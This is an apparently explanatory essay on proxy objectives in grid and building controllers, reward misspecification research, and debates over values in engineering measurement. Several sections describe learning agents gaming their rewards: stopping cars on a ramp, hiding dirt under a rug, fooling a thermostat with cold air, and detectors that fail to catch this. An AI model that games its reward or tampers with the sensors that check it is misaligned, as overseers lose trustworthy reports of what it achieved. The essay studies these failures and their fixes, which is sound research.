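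Adding one point for every step survived also solves the problem, since each stressed step is then worth half a point instead of minus half. The bonus doesn't change the ranking of two plans that both last all day, but a plan that ends early loses the points for the remaining steps. If the reward counts only survival and the rules let the agent disconnect customers, however, the agent may cut off a town to relieve a line that an operator could have relieved another way.

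RL2Grid, a benchmark published by Enrico Marchesini and colleagues in 2025, addresses part of this. The team developed it with grid operators, using the French operator RTE's simulation software, and set standard tasks and rewards so that researchers could compare algorithms fairly. They added operators' rules of thumb, such as leaving the grid alone while its lines are comfortably within their limits. They also added safety constraints, based on operators' expertise, that handle some dangers separately from the reward.

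The operators' rules of thumb include knowledge that a simple reward leaves out. Every switching action carries some risk, and control room staff find a familiar layout easier to manage, but a reward based on line loadings accounts for neither. The rules also require a threshold, because someone has to decide what "comfortably" means. An agent that may act only when a line passes 95% of its limit will switch less often than one that may act at 80%, but it will have less time to respond to a problem.

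### What a lost megawatt-hour is worth

A fixed penalty for a blackout treats the loss of a village and the loss of a capital city as the same event. A more careful reward could charge the agent for the energy that customers do not receive:

cost of outage = value of lost load × energy not supplied

The value of lost load is an estimate of what a megawatt-hour of supply is worth to customers who lose it, usually far more than the price of electricity. At $10,000 per MWh, cutting 10 MW for two hours costs $200,000. The British government used such a value in 2013 to decide how often it would accept a shortage. It valued lost load at about £17,000 per MWh and estimated that a megawatt of new generating capacity cost about £47,000 a year. New capacity was therefore worth building only if it prevented more than about 2.8 hours of shortage a year, and the government set its standard at three hours.

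Estimates of the value of avoiding an outage depend on the question researchers ask. People usually demand more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one, so asking about compensation produces a higher estimate, which justifies building more power plants. For a customer drawing two kilowatts, PG&E's price of about $3.13 for a minute without power comes to about $94,000 per MWh, several times the British figure.

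A single value also hides who loses power. The 10 MW could supply a cold-storage warehouse or several thousand homes, and the formula gives $200,000 for both. It also gives the same figure for a ten-hour outage in one small district as for one-hour outages in ten districts of the same size, although food spoils and medical batteries run down during the longer outage. Using different values for different customers is not necessarily fairer. If businesses report losses of $40,000 per MWh and households $5,000, an agent that minimises cost will cut off the households every time. If the values are based on what people would pay, the agent will also tend to protect rich neighbourhoods before poor ones.

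An operator who finds that unacceptable can set constraints instead, such as requiring that hospitals keep power and that no district goes without it for more than two hours while others have it. The simulator must then record which customers each substation serves. A reward computed only from line loadings and total demand leaves this information out, so even a well-trained agent could not take it into account.

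### Voltage limits in the Iberian blackout

Protective equipment also acts by comparing a measurement with a limit. On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The October 2025 factual report by an expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a chain of disconnections as the voltage rose. In the first large one, near Granada, a transformer that connected wind and solar plants to the grid tripped and removed about 355 MW. Its protection responded to high voltage on the plants' 220 kV side, while the voltage on the 400 kV transmission side was still within the range that Spain allowed.

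The plants had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it for the remaining plants, and more of them tripped. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while most of continental Europe allows up to 420 kV. The higher limit gave the grid operator more freedom in ordinary conditions but left little room below the levels at which plants disconnect to protect themselves. A plant owner who sets a low trip level, or measures voltage on the side where it is relatively higher, protects the plant's equipment but puts customers across the peninsula at greater risk of losing power.

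## What stronger optimisation does to an instrumented objective

The protection that tripped near Granada could respond to its voltage reading only by disconnecting a transformer. A learned controller can try many more actions, and the more it can try, the more likely it is to find a state that scores well on the proxy but is not what the operators want. A proxy can therefore work for years under a thermostat or a human operator and then fail under a stronger optimiser, even if nobody has changed the sensors or the formula.

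For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because under normal driving, people on faster roads arrive sooner. Suppose 19 cars are on a highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 slow to 15 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp for good, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second, and the average over all 20 cars is 19 metres per second. A controller that maximises average speed would therefore keep the car on the ramp. Human drivers rarely stop there indefinitely, so the problem would not show up in records of ordinary traffic.

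### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about objectives that omit something people care about. It rests on these assumptions:

- People care about several quantities and always want more of each.
- The quantities compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- Each quantity has a lowest possible value.
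- The objective counts only some of the quantities, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
- The optimiser keeps going until it has pushed the objective as high as it can go.

If this process settles in a final state, every quantity the objective omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a quantity that the objective counts. That would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

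Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two quantities, happiness and beauty. For a building, they could be warmth (x) and fresh air (y). The true value is x + y, neither quantity can fall below zero, and the resource limit is:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the building starts with 3 of each and the controller counts only warmth, it could go through these states:

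| Warmth | Fresh air | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of fresh air adds only 0.08 units of warmth, but the controller does it anyway because fresh air has no weight in the objective. A controller too weak to get past the second row would have improved the building, and the building's owner might conclude that warmth was a good objective. Stronger software with the same objective would then lose more than the weak controller had gained.

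Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be as large as you like if, roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and some omitted quantity can fall far enough. Neth finds this condition unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, the quantity may not be able to fall that far. If the building starts with 2 units of each, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25, because there were only 2 units of fresh air to lose. Second, the condition excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although a proxy can plainly do harm under such a measure too.

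Neth proposes a different condition. If some quantity omitted from the objective is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that quantity at its minimum is worse than today's, then full optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A building manager can apply this by asking whether any amount of warmth would make up for having no fresh air.

### What physical limits change

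Real plants don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the minimum may be tolerable. If a mechanical stop keeps a ventilation damper from closing fully, a controller that ignores air quality can reduce the outdoor air only to the amount the stop lets through. The occupants' protection then depends on where someone set the stop.

People also stop wanting more of some things once they have enough. Most of the building rewards described earlier don't increase with comfort once the temperature is within its band, so trading fresh air for more warmth adds nothing to the comfort reward. But the energy term usually keeps raising the reward as energy use falls, until the plant is off. Because outdoor air takes energy to heat or cool, a controller whose reward includes energy but not air quality is likely to bring in as little outdoor air as its limits allow, even when everyone is warm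 enough.

Some quantities don't compete. With only one valve on the office floor, a controller can't trade warmth at the desks for warmth at the thermostat. Separate valves would let an engineer warm the cold desks, but they would also let a controller with the wrong objective stop heating every desk far from the thermostat. Whether added equipment makes a building more or less comfortable can therefore depend on the controller's objective.

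Weather, occupants and breakdowns also affect a plant, so the controller may never reach the state that scores best on its objective. Neth accepts that this lack of control might prevent the failure, but thinks it unwise to count on it.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

An early set of experiments tested how stronger learning agents respond to flawed rewards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. They sorted the faults into three kinds, each of which matches a choice that engineers make when they build an objective:

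| Fault | Example from traffic | Matching choice in a building | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | How much energy a degree is worth | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong quantity | Speed in place of journey time | Air temperature in place of comfort | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | One thermostat for many rooms | 1 of 1 |

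Nine cases that researchers designed themselves are too few to establish that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting it wrongly, though these counts may suggest it. The table also understates the harm from wrong weights, because it covers only the effect of making the agents' neural networks bigger. In one of the three apparently harmless cases, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

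In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. An operator who upgraded the software in small steps would have seen average speed rise and would have had little warning before the behaviour changed.

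Pan and colleagues also made agents stronger in ways other than enlarging their networks. When they let a traffic agent control acceleration more finely, it scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the true reward. When they gave the COVID-19 agent better information by increasing random testing for infection, its true reward also tended to fall slightly. Better valves and sensors could similarly make a previously harmless fault in a plant's objective harmful.

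Whether an agent has failed depends on what the researchers count as the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of restricting people who see little sign of illness, but someone who gives that no weight would call it a success.

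In the insulin simulation, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is based on the cost of treatment, a choice that reflects the view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator with the roles reversed: health is the true reward, and the proxy prioritises saving money. An agent that cuts costs at the expense of health could succeed by the first true reward and fail by the second.

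### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) is a small simulation study of a robot whose job is to carry dirt to a bin. The floor has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one with the bin. A sensor scores the robot by counting the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can also raise its score without delivering the dirt, either by covering it with a rug or by picking it up and keeping it.

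Osei first wrote two sets of fixed instructions and tried them on 20 layouts. With one set, the robot covered all the dirt, delivered none and scored 24.0 on the sensor. With the other, it tried to deliver all the dirt, delivered an average of 3.6 units and scored 23.9. The sensor score therefore could not be used to tell whether the robot had delivered any dirt.

A learning agent trained only on the sensor's score, with some guidance towards dirt and the bin, also delivered nothing in the end. Osei says it discovered both exploits, but in the final test it used only the rug, covering two dirty cells.

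The proposed repair subtracts two points each time the robot covers dirt, and two if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a cell raises the sensor's score by one, so it now loses a point overall. Osei also proves a simple identity for this simulation:

gain in sensor score = dirt delivered + dishonest acts

The repaired robot no longer covered anything and delivered two units. Its sensor score rose by three, so by the identity one dishonest act remained. That act must have been picking up a unit without delivering it, although Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits. The fourth unit stayed on the floor. Poor navigation, which Osei blames for the incomplete result, may explain this, but the repair did not completely remove the second problem.

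If software stopped the robot after one dishonest act, the identity would guarantee that the dirt delivered was at most one unit less than the gain in the sensor's score. Osei hasn't tested this version, and a robot that did nothing would also satisfy the guarantee.

A bigger limitation is that someone had to know both exploits before writing the penalties. The robot also learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of training data. In an earlier version, the software overwrote those examples and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent, so the penalties were not enough by themselves. Osei also trained and tested the learning agents on only one layout. A company using this method on a real cleaning robot would have to find the exploits, detect them reliably and provide good examples for each kind of building.

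### Proxies that work only under the old policy

A policy is the rule by which a controller or a person chooses actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under some familiar policy, such as ordinary driving. They call a proxy correlated with a goal if, under the familiar policy, situations that score higher on the proxy also tend to score higher on the goal. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and doing worse on the goal than the familiar policy did.

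They tested a way to prevent this, which is to reward the agent for the proxy but penalise it for reaching situations that were rare under the old policy. These are the scores on the true reward in three of their simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Simulation | Old policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
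| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave much worse results than keeping the old policy. With the penalty, the agents achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin treatment, but only about 11% in the pandemic. A good pandemic policy may differ so much from the old one that staying close to the old one rules out most of the benefit. These results somewhat overstate what an operator could achieve, because the team chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which an operator usually can't measure.

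The penalty applies to the system's resulting state as well as to the agent's actions. In the insulin simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted almost identically to the old policy each time, yet the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A heating controller that opens its valve slightly less every five minutes could likewise leave a building cold by evening, although no single command looks unusual.

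Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement. With r for the correlation between proxy and goal, it is:

gain on the goal ≥ (gain on the proxy − √(1 − r²) × distance) ÷ r

The distance measures how much the new policy's situations differ from the old policy's, and the gains are in standard deviations under the old policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5. At a distance of 0.6, the goal must improve by at least 0.175. At a distance of 1, the formula gives −0.125, so the new policy may have made things worse. The same improvement in the proxy is therefore better evidence of real progress when it comes from a smaller change in behaviour.

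The proof assumes that the agent never enters a situation that was impossible under the old policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, face the same difficulty. They train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst goal consistent with the known correlation. In five simulations, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. But the correlation provides no information about situations that never arose under the old policy, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. They excluded runs that entered such situations from the scores and reported separately how often these situations occurred.

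One version of their method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known quantities and that only the weights are uncertain. It performed best when that assumption held, and less well when the goal included a quantity that had been left out. This version could help a designer who is unsure how much comfort is worth, but it would help less if nobody had thought to include air quality.

Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that an agent optimising the repaired reward does at least as well on the goal as the old policy.

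All of this work uses the old policy as its standard, and that choice is a value judgment. If the old controller left the corner office cold, a new one that stays close to it will probably do the same. The building's total score can also improve while that office gets colder, because the guarantee covers the total and not each person's share.

### Acting on the sensor

There are two ways a controller can bring a thermostat's reading to the setpoint without cooling the whole office floor, and they need different fixes. Suppose the air across the floor is at 26 °C and the setpoint is 22 °C. The controller might exploit a gap in coverage by cooling only the end of the floor where the thermostat is, so the reading is accurate for that end only. Or it might act on the sensor by blowing a thin stream of cold air at the thermostat, which then shows 22 °C while the air around the people next to it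 is still at 26 °C.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the second case as a change in the relationship between what matters for the task and the information the reward uses. A thermometer a metre from the thermostat would reveal the cold stream, but it would show the same temperature as the thermostat if the controller had cooled that whole end. The engineer should fix a gap in coverage by adding sensors elsewhere. If the controller can act on the sensor, adding more sensors that it can also act on would not help. The engineer has to move the sensor away from the vent, shield it or compare it with one that the controller can't affect.

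Osei's robot could do both. The rug hid dirt on the floor from the sensor. Dirt that the robot carried was a gap in coverage, because the sensor checked only the floor. But cases don't always divide neatly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of such behaviour, separates flawed rewards from environments that leave loopholes open, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy.

Researchers have also deliberately built sensor faults into simulated robots. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), one running robot is supposed to have a sensor that overestimates its speed when it gets too close to the ground, so the reward includes a bonus for running fast with the front of the body very low. In a separate robot-arm task, a standard learning algorithm consistently found the built-in exploit if a target in one of the episodes lay in the area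 where the exploit worked. Because the researchers added these faults themselves, the experiments don't show how often real sensors have faults that a controller could use.

People can also tamper with sensors, and they have an incentive to do so when they can bet on the readings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that France's weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after users of the betting site Polymarket won money on unexpected jumps in the Paris temperature. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports jumps of 4 °C and 5 °C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April.

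The bets depended on the day's highest temperature, so a short spike was enough to decide them. If someone raised the reading by 5 °C for ten minutes, the day's average would rise by only about 0.03 °C, so bets on the average would have been much harder to rig this way. The airport also uses the readings to operate safely, so tampering could endanger people who had nothing to do with the bets.

### Limits and human takeover

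A proxy need not fail under a strong optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the controller holds every omitted quantity at its present level, and the objective values the rest correctly, any gain on the objective is a real gain. A minimum flow of outdoor air roughly holds air quality in this way. However, someone first has to realise that the omitted quantity matters. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general replace the difficulty of writing a good reward with the difficulty of writing good limits.

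Engineers often use a separate controller to enforce limits. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that learned controllers rarely replace conventional ones completely. They describe an energy system with storage in which a lower-level controller adjusts each command to keep the plant within its limits, whether the command came from a learning agent or from model predictive control. This adjustment alone gives the agent too little feedback during training, so the designers also added penalties to its reward.

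Human supervision can help as well. In one version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people check the state at regular intervals and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. If the machine could do enormous damage for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. But it can make steady improvements if it wastes nothing, people always base its objective on the quantities that matter most at the time, and it changes things slowly enough for them to respond. A manager may have hours to notice that a building is getting colder, whereas PG&E's fast-trip settings cut the power within a tenth of a second.

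Neth doubts that people can usually measure all these quantities or know which matters most, since they use proxies precisely because they can't. A less demanding rule is to stop optimising when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. Even this can be difficult, because the damage may take time to appear, and a manager who receives more complaints in January has to work out whether the new controller or the weather caused them.

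Software can also monitor for problems, with mixed results. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The hotel system's automatic handover responds only to temperature, so stale air would not trigger it.

Evidence from real plants is mixed. The learned controller in the commercial cooling trials saved energy without apparent harm to comfort, but it operated within limits that people had set. PJM's batteries, which used no learning, sometimes made shortages worse by following their signal. Neither case shows what happens when a stronger optimiser replaces a weaker one at the same plant with the same objective. To test that, an operator could alternate a simple controller with a stronger one and record something the objective leaves out, such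 as the temperature at every desk.

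## Whether engineers can keep value judgments out

Engineers could argue that the client decides what a building is for, and that their own job is to measure accurately and build something that works. Philosophers have argued about a similar division of labour in science since the 1950s. According to the value-free ideal, scientists may use moral and social values to choose a research topic or decide what to do with a result, but not to weigh the evidence. If scientists can work this way, engineers may be able to leave the value judgments in a controller's objective to someone else.

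### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot work this way. The argument has four steps:

- Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
- Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
- A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgment.

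A company checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison needs stronger evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake would do more harm. Rudner took both examples from factory quality control, so his argument applied to engineering from the start. He considered it better than the usual complaint that scientists have biases and choose their own topics. A defender of value-free science can reply to that complaint that choosing a topic comes before the science and that good scientists try to limit their biases, but deciding that the evidence is sufficient is part of the science itself. Scientists who ignore this decision still make it, Rudner wrote, but "unconsciously, haphazardly".

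Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Scientists can also make harmful mistakes when they choose a method, classify data or interpret results. In tests of whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, some undosed animals get cancer anyway, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. As with an alarm level, if they set a stricter standard, they wrongly blame fewer harmless chemicals but miss more harmful ones. For Douglas, the cost of banning a chemical is relevant to how much proof of harm to demand, but values aren't evidence, so that cost is no reason to believe the chemical is safe.

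Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reply that the argument shows only that scientists can be wrong, which defenders of the ideal already accept. They add that scientists rarely accept a theory because of a single statistical test, and that bringing in social values would make scientific disputes harder to settle, because people have no shared way to resolve disagreements about values. These are good points about theories that researchers can test for decades, but they help an engineer less, because a controller has to act on current readings. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves distinguish evidence that is sufficient for science from evidence that is sufficient for a practical decision.

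### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first step, holding that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that it contains no live virus doesn't specify which. Henschen gives a similar example in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?*, where a probability of 0.95 might be high enough for a test on mice but not for one on children. A doctor and a vet need different standards, and each can apply their own if the scientist reports the probability instead of simply declaring the vaccine clean.

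Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 95%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which could also be wrong. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, answers that scientists can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. A scientist who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 90% or 100% should report 95%.

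Douglas objects on more practical grounds that scientists choose methods and discard doubtful data before they have any probability to report, and the people who receive the figure may never hear about those choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate results. A similar problem arises when software shows an operator a green, amber or red light, because someone must choose the probability at which the light turns amber.

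### A controller with nobody to report to

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and no one reads a probability before each one, but people can supply the costs in advance. Suppose a controller protects the water pipes in an empty office, and the manager estimates that needless heating costs $100 and a burst pipe $10,000. By the cost rule for thresholds, the controller should heat whenever the chance of freezing is above about 1%. The engineer supplies the probability and the manager supplies the costs, as Jeffrey wanted.

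Jeffrey's main worry, that scientists can't foresee how people will use a result, hardly applies here. Jeffrey accepted that in industrial quality control the context usually makes the intended action clear, and the engineer of this controller knows that it will use its estimate to turn the heating on or off. The worry does apply if a company sells the same software to a warehouse and a hospital, which is a good reason to let each buyer enter how bad each kind of error would be. The software still needs a default until they do, and many buyers may never change it.

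Douglas's objection is harder to answer. Suppose the sensor by the pipes fails on a cold night after three mild ones. If the software fills the gap with the recent pattern for that time of day, as the hotel system of Ali and colleagues does, it might estimate a 0.2% chance of freezing and leave the heating off. If it uses the outdoor forecast instead, it might estimate 3% and turn the heating on. The manager's costs are the same in both cases, but the engineer's method for filling gaps determines whether the pipes are protected.

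Even the format in which the software stores a probability can matter. If it rounds to the nearest whole percent, it records a 0.4% chance of freezing as zero. It will then leave the heating off even if the manager enters a cost of $1 million for a burst pipe, which makes the expected loss $4,000. Storing more decimal places solves this, but the engineer must first realise that small probabilities matter in this building.

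Some controllers can hedge by acting partially. Jeffrey pointed out that a gambler who is less sure can bet less, but a skater testing thin ice can't "fall in only part way". Similarly, a valve can open by 30%, but a device that cuts the power to a line must either cut it or leave it on. Opening a valve partway avoids a sharp threshold, but someone still has to decide how far it should open at each level of risk.

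### Error costs inside a classifier

In some systems, the costs assigned to errors shape the model during training, so the operator can't simply apply them afterwards. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) studies models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. During training, software adjusts the model to reduce the total cost of its errors, and someone has to decide what each kind of error costs. A cautious bank will put a high cost on lending to people who don't repay, while a bank keen to grow will put a high cost on turning away good customers. The two banks will get different models from the same records. If an engineer enters no costs, training treats both kinds of error as equally bad, as a default threshold of 0.5 does.

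Karaca concludes that engineers need to find out how much risk the model's intended users can accept. This may not be enough, because the users aren't the only people affected. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it harms that person, but the bank's own costs include only the business it loses.

Karaca agrees with Jeffrey on one point, that measuring how well a model fits the data requires no social values once someone has chosen the test data and the metric. Karaca also treats the reasons for choosing a metric as purely factual, which is less convincing. Someone who ranks maintenance models by F1 has also chosen how to trade false alarms against missed failures.

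Engineers can keep many of these costs out of a model by training it to estimate probabilities. The manager of the office with the water pipes could then change the costs without retraining the model. But a simple model can't be accurate in every situation. If only one night in a hundred is freezing, a model trained for the lowest average error may be accurate on mild nights and inaccurate on the nights when pipes burst. To correct this, the engineer has to decide that errors on freezing nights matter more, which means considering the harm before the model estimates any probability.

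### Values in a separate decision analysis

MacGillivray accepts that values affect which risks people study and which remedies they consider, but wants to keep values out of risk assessment, the technical work of estimating how likely and how large a harm is. MacGillivray would leave value judgments to a separate decision analysis, which lists the options, estimates the consequences of each and ranks the options by openly stated values.

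One reason is that nobody can judge how bad an error would be without knowing the options. Overestimating the risk of a flood may do little harm if the response is a better evacuation plan, but a lot if the response is to move a whole town. Another reason is that hidden caution can be counted twice. Suppose the manager considers a burst pipe 100 times as bad as needless heating, which implies heating when the chance of freezing reaches 1%. If the engineer doubles every estimate of that chance to be safe and doesn't tell the manager, the controller heats when the true chance is only 0.5%, as if a burst pipe were about 200 times as bad.

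For technical choices such as how to fill a gap in the data, MacGillivray recommends trying several reasonable methods and showing how the result changes. The engineer would report both 0.2% and 3%, showing the manager that the answer depends on the method. The controller still needs a single figure, so the engineer could combine the two, weighting each by how likely its method is to be right. Heating is justified if the forecast method gets a weight of nearly 30% or more. That weight is a factual matter that past sensor failures could help settle, so this approach answers much of Douglas's objection.

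This is only a partial answer. If the building has had only two such failures, the engineer has to guess the weight or collect more data. Another winter of testing costs money and may leave the pipes at risk. MacGillivray says that the effort put into analysing uncertainty should match the scale of the problem, but someone still has to judge how bad the problem is. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) make the general point in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, a reply to MacGillivray. They accept that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves tradeoffs no formal method can resolve.

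Keeping the estimates as neutral as possible is still worthwhile. It lets a manager change the costs without guessing what the engineer has already allowed for.

### How seismologists measured earthquakes

If technical choices involve values, one remedy is to let the people affected help make those choices. Some philosophers recommend this for measurement. In one project, staff and beneficiaries of a British charity helped design a measure of well-being. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that a measure designed this way may fail as a measurement.

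On this view, a numerical scale needs equal steps to represent equal differences, so that subtraction makes sense. Its results should also be stable and agree across instruments. Temperature scales meet these requirements. Ohnesorge argues that nobody has yet shown that scores of well-being or mental health do, and uses seismology as an example of scientists succeeding.

Early earthquake scales measured intensity, the strength of the effects at a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". Scientists used residents' reports to make maps that helped locate faults and dangerous areas. But nobody could show that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from VI to VIII. The damage and the seismograph readings also sometimes indicated different levels for the same place.

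In 1935, Charles Richter published a scale based on the largest swing that an earthquake produces on a seismograph:

magnitude = log₁₀(largest swing ÷ swing from a standard earthquake at the same distance)

A seismograph swing ten times as large adds one to an earthquake's magnitude. Seismologists later adopted the moment scale, which uses the area of the fault that slipped, how far it slipped and how rigid the rock is. They can measure moment consistently across regions and instruments, and it approximates the energy released.

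To get this precision, seismologists redefined the size of an earthquake. They measured what happened at its source instead of its effects on people, and they excluded residents from designing and testing the new scales. These scales gave each earthquake a single number, which was little use for mapping where the ground would shake most dangerously. In this century, seismologists revived intensity scales based on residents' reports to help reduce that danger.

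Ohnesorge concludes that designers will often have to choose between a successful measurement and one that serves the people affected. One case can't establish how often this happens, and a century of failed attempts to turn intensity into a proper quantity doesn't prove that it was impossible. Ohnesorge still wants experts to choose measures that are politically legitimate and serve people's interests in the medium or long term, but leaves open how to ensure this.

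For a controller, the example supports separating the measurement from the objective. Tenants shouldn't vote on how to calibrate a thermometer, but they can reasonably ask for a say in which thermometer the controller uses and how much each degree counts. Controllers subtract readings from setpoints, which favours quantities like temperature over evidence like complaints, even when the complaints are closer to what people care about. Equal changes in temperature also may not produce equal changes in discomfort.

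### Vague goals and hard choices

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, want the people a system affects to be involved throughout its design. They start from the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Words such as "safe" and "comfortable" are vague in the same way. Nobody can point to the exact temperature at which a room stops being comfortable.

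Dobbe and colleagues discuss several responses to vagueness. If a vague term has a true boundary that we just don't know, a machine might learn it from people's behaviour. But some goals can't be learned this way, because the behaviour is hard to observe or observing it would invade people's privacy. If values are too varied for any one description, people need to be able to refuse a system, though refusal alone doesn't produce a better one. If a community's agreement fixes what a word means, developers can use the agreed definition, but different communities may define it differently. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness and that people have to deliberate.

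The idea of a hard choice comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better and the two aren't equal, yet it may matter a lot which one people choose. Suppose one heating plan keeps everyone slightly cool, while another keeps most people comfortable and three people cold. A manager may be unable to say that either is better. If the plans were exactly equal, making one $5 cheaper would settle the matter, but it doesn't. Collecting more temperature data wouldn't settle it either.

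Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers settle in advance only the questions that would otherwise stop the system from working, and leave the rest to the people affected. Those people need ways to object at every stage, and if they can't agree, not building the system should remain an option. They also need to be able to leave or be heard. Being heard matters more for an office worker, who can't easily move to another building because of the heating.

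Dobbe and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about design but don't test whether it produces better systems. Their rule for dividing the questions also depends on what "working" means. A controller that saves energy but leaves the corner office cold works for the landlord but not for the person in that office. Deliberation may also end without agreement, and the controller still needs a setpoint before winter.

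The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Ohnesorge writes about measurement scales and Dobbe and colleagues write about the whole design. They would probably disagree about a comfort score that tenants helped to create. Ohnesorge would doubt that it measured a real quantity, while Dobbe and colleagues would welcome the tenants' involvement. A controller could use the score anyway, because an objective only has to rank outcomes in a way that people can accept. But the building's managers shouldn't present a score of 90 as a scientific measurement of comfort.

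### What engineers can hand over

Other people can make many of the choices in an objective, but the engineer usually keeps part of each one:

| Choice | Who else could make it | What the engineer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a burst pipe compared with needless heating | The building's manager | The value the software uses until someone enters one |
| Weight on comfort | The landlord and tenants | Which weights to test and which results to show |
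| How to fill gaps in sensor data | A standards body | What to do when the standard doesn't fit |
| Accuracy on rare freezing nights | The manager, if told about the problem | Whether to look for the problem |

Engineers can influence which value judgment people make by choosing which options to show them. In the simulated house in Brussels, the weight on comfort made little difference once it was high, so a family shown only high weights would reasonably conclude that the choice didn't matter. People also find it easier to judge outcomes than numbers, as the facility managers in the commercial cooling trials did, so an engineer would do better to show them a week of room temperatures than to ask them for a weight.

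Fixed rules can relieve individual engineers of some choices. MacGillivray points out that regulators often prescribe methods, which leaves analysts less freedom than philosophers tend to assume, but concedes that this only moves the judgment to the institution that writes the rules. That can be an improvement, since an institution has more time and authority than one engineer, but it can also do harm if the institution doesn't explain its assumptions and engineers apply the rule where those assumptions don't hold.

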